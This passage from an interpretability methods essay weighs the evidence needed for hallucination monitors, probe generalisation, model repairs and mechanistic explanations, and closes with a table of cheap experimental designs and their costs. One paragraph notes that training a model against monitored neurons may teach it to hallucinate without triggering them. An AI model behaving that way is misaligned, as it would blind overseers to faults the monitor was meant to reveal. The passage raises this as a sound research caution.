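A monitor that warns of likely hallucinations doesn't need to read the neurons that cause them, just as a barometer can help forecast storms without causing them. If developers used Gao and colleagues' classifiers as a warning system, it would hardly matter that the list of neurons isn't unique or stable, as long as the warnings stayed accurate. Requiring retraining experiments before anyone uses such a monitor would delay a useful tool for the sake of information its users don't need.

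A detector must be accurate in the setting where people use it. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes that Cavus and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.974 on biomedical questions but 0.628 on web search questions, so the method could be valuable in a hospital and nearly useless in a search engine. Detectors built from single neurons can also fail badly on data from a new source, as the experiments on copying IP addresses showed. The quick diagnostics for sparse probes help, but testing on data from the intended setting matters more.

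Developers need causal evidence for a monitor once they use its readings to change the model. If they train the model to keep the monitored neurons inactive, it may learn to hallucinate without activating them. The correlation that made the monitor useful would then disappear.

Repairing a model requires causal evidence from the start, because changing a by-product leaves the fault in place and may damage something else. It doesn't require a complete explanation, though, as the success of ROME's edits shows. The direct test is to try the repair, compare its effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere, and look for side effects.

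Explanations need the most evidence, since the same successful repair often fits several accounts of how the network works. Whether that evidence is worth its cost depends on how the explanation will be used. A claim that all language models need a certain mechanism could redirect years of research, so it is worth spending a few thousand dollars on extra seeds.

For each kind of claim, the table lists the design that can support it with the least computing. The estimates are rough and cover only computing. For experiments on trained networks, they assume a model with 4 billion weights and short prompts unless the table gives another size.

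| Claim | Cheapest adequate design | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| This unit predicts the behaviour | A probe tested on new data from the intended setting, and on randomized networks if the claim is that training created the signal | A few dollars |
| This unit affects the behaviour in this network | Ablation on 500 prompts, compared with 99 matched random sets | Under $1 |
| This unit carries a particular piece of information to the output | Patching in both directions between prompts that differ only in that information | Under $1 |
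| These units matter most | Exact ablation of every unit, or attribution patching with exact tests of the top units and a random sample of the rest | $65 for exact ablation |
| This repair works | A trial of the repair against an equally large change elsewhere, with tests for side effects | A few dollars, plus any retraining |
| Networks trained this way usually have such a unit | The same search and ablation in ten or more public seeds | Tens of dollars |
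| Training on this text changed the model's response to it | Difference-in-differences on saved checkpoints | $180 for 12 billion weights |
| A unit's starting weights decided its role | Controlled initialization in small networks, with several data orders and equally large edits to other units | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
| Networks need this property to learn | Paired training runs with a manipulation check, a placebo and enough seeds for the expected effect | $8,800 for 1 billion weights, three conditions and five seeds |
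| The finding applies to larger models | The same experiment at three or more sizes | About 7% more than the largest size alone |
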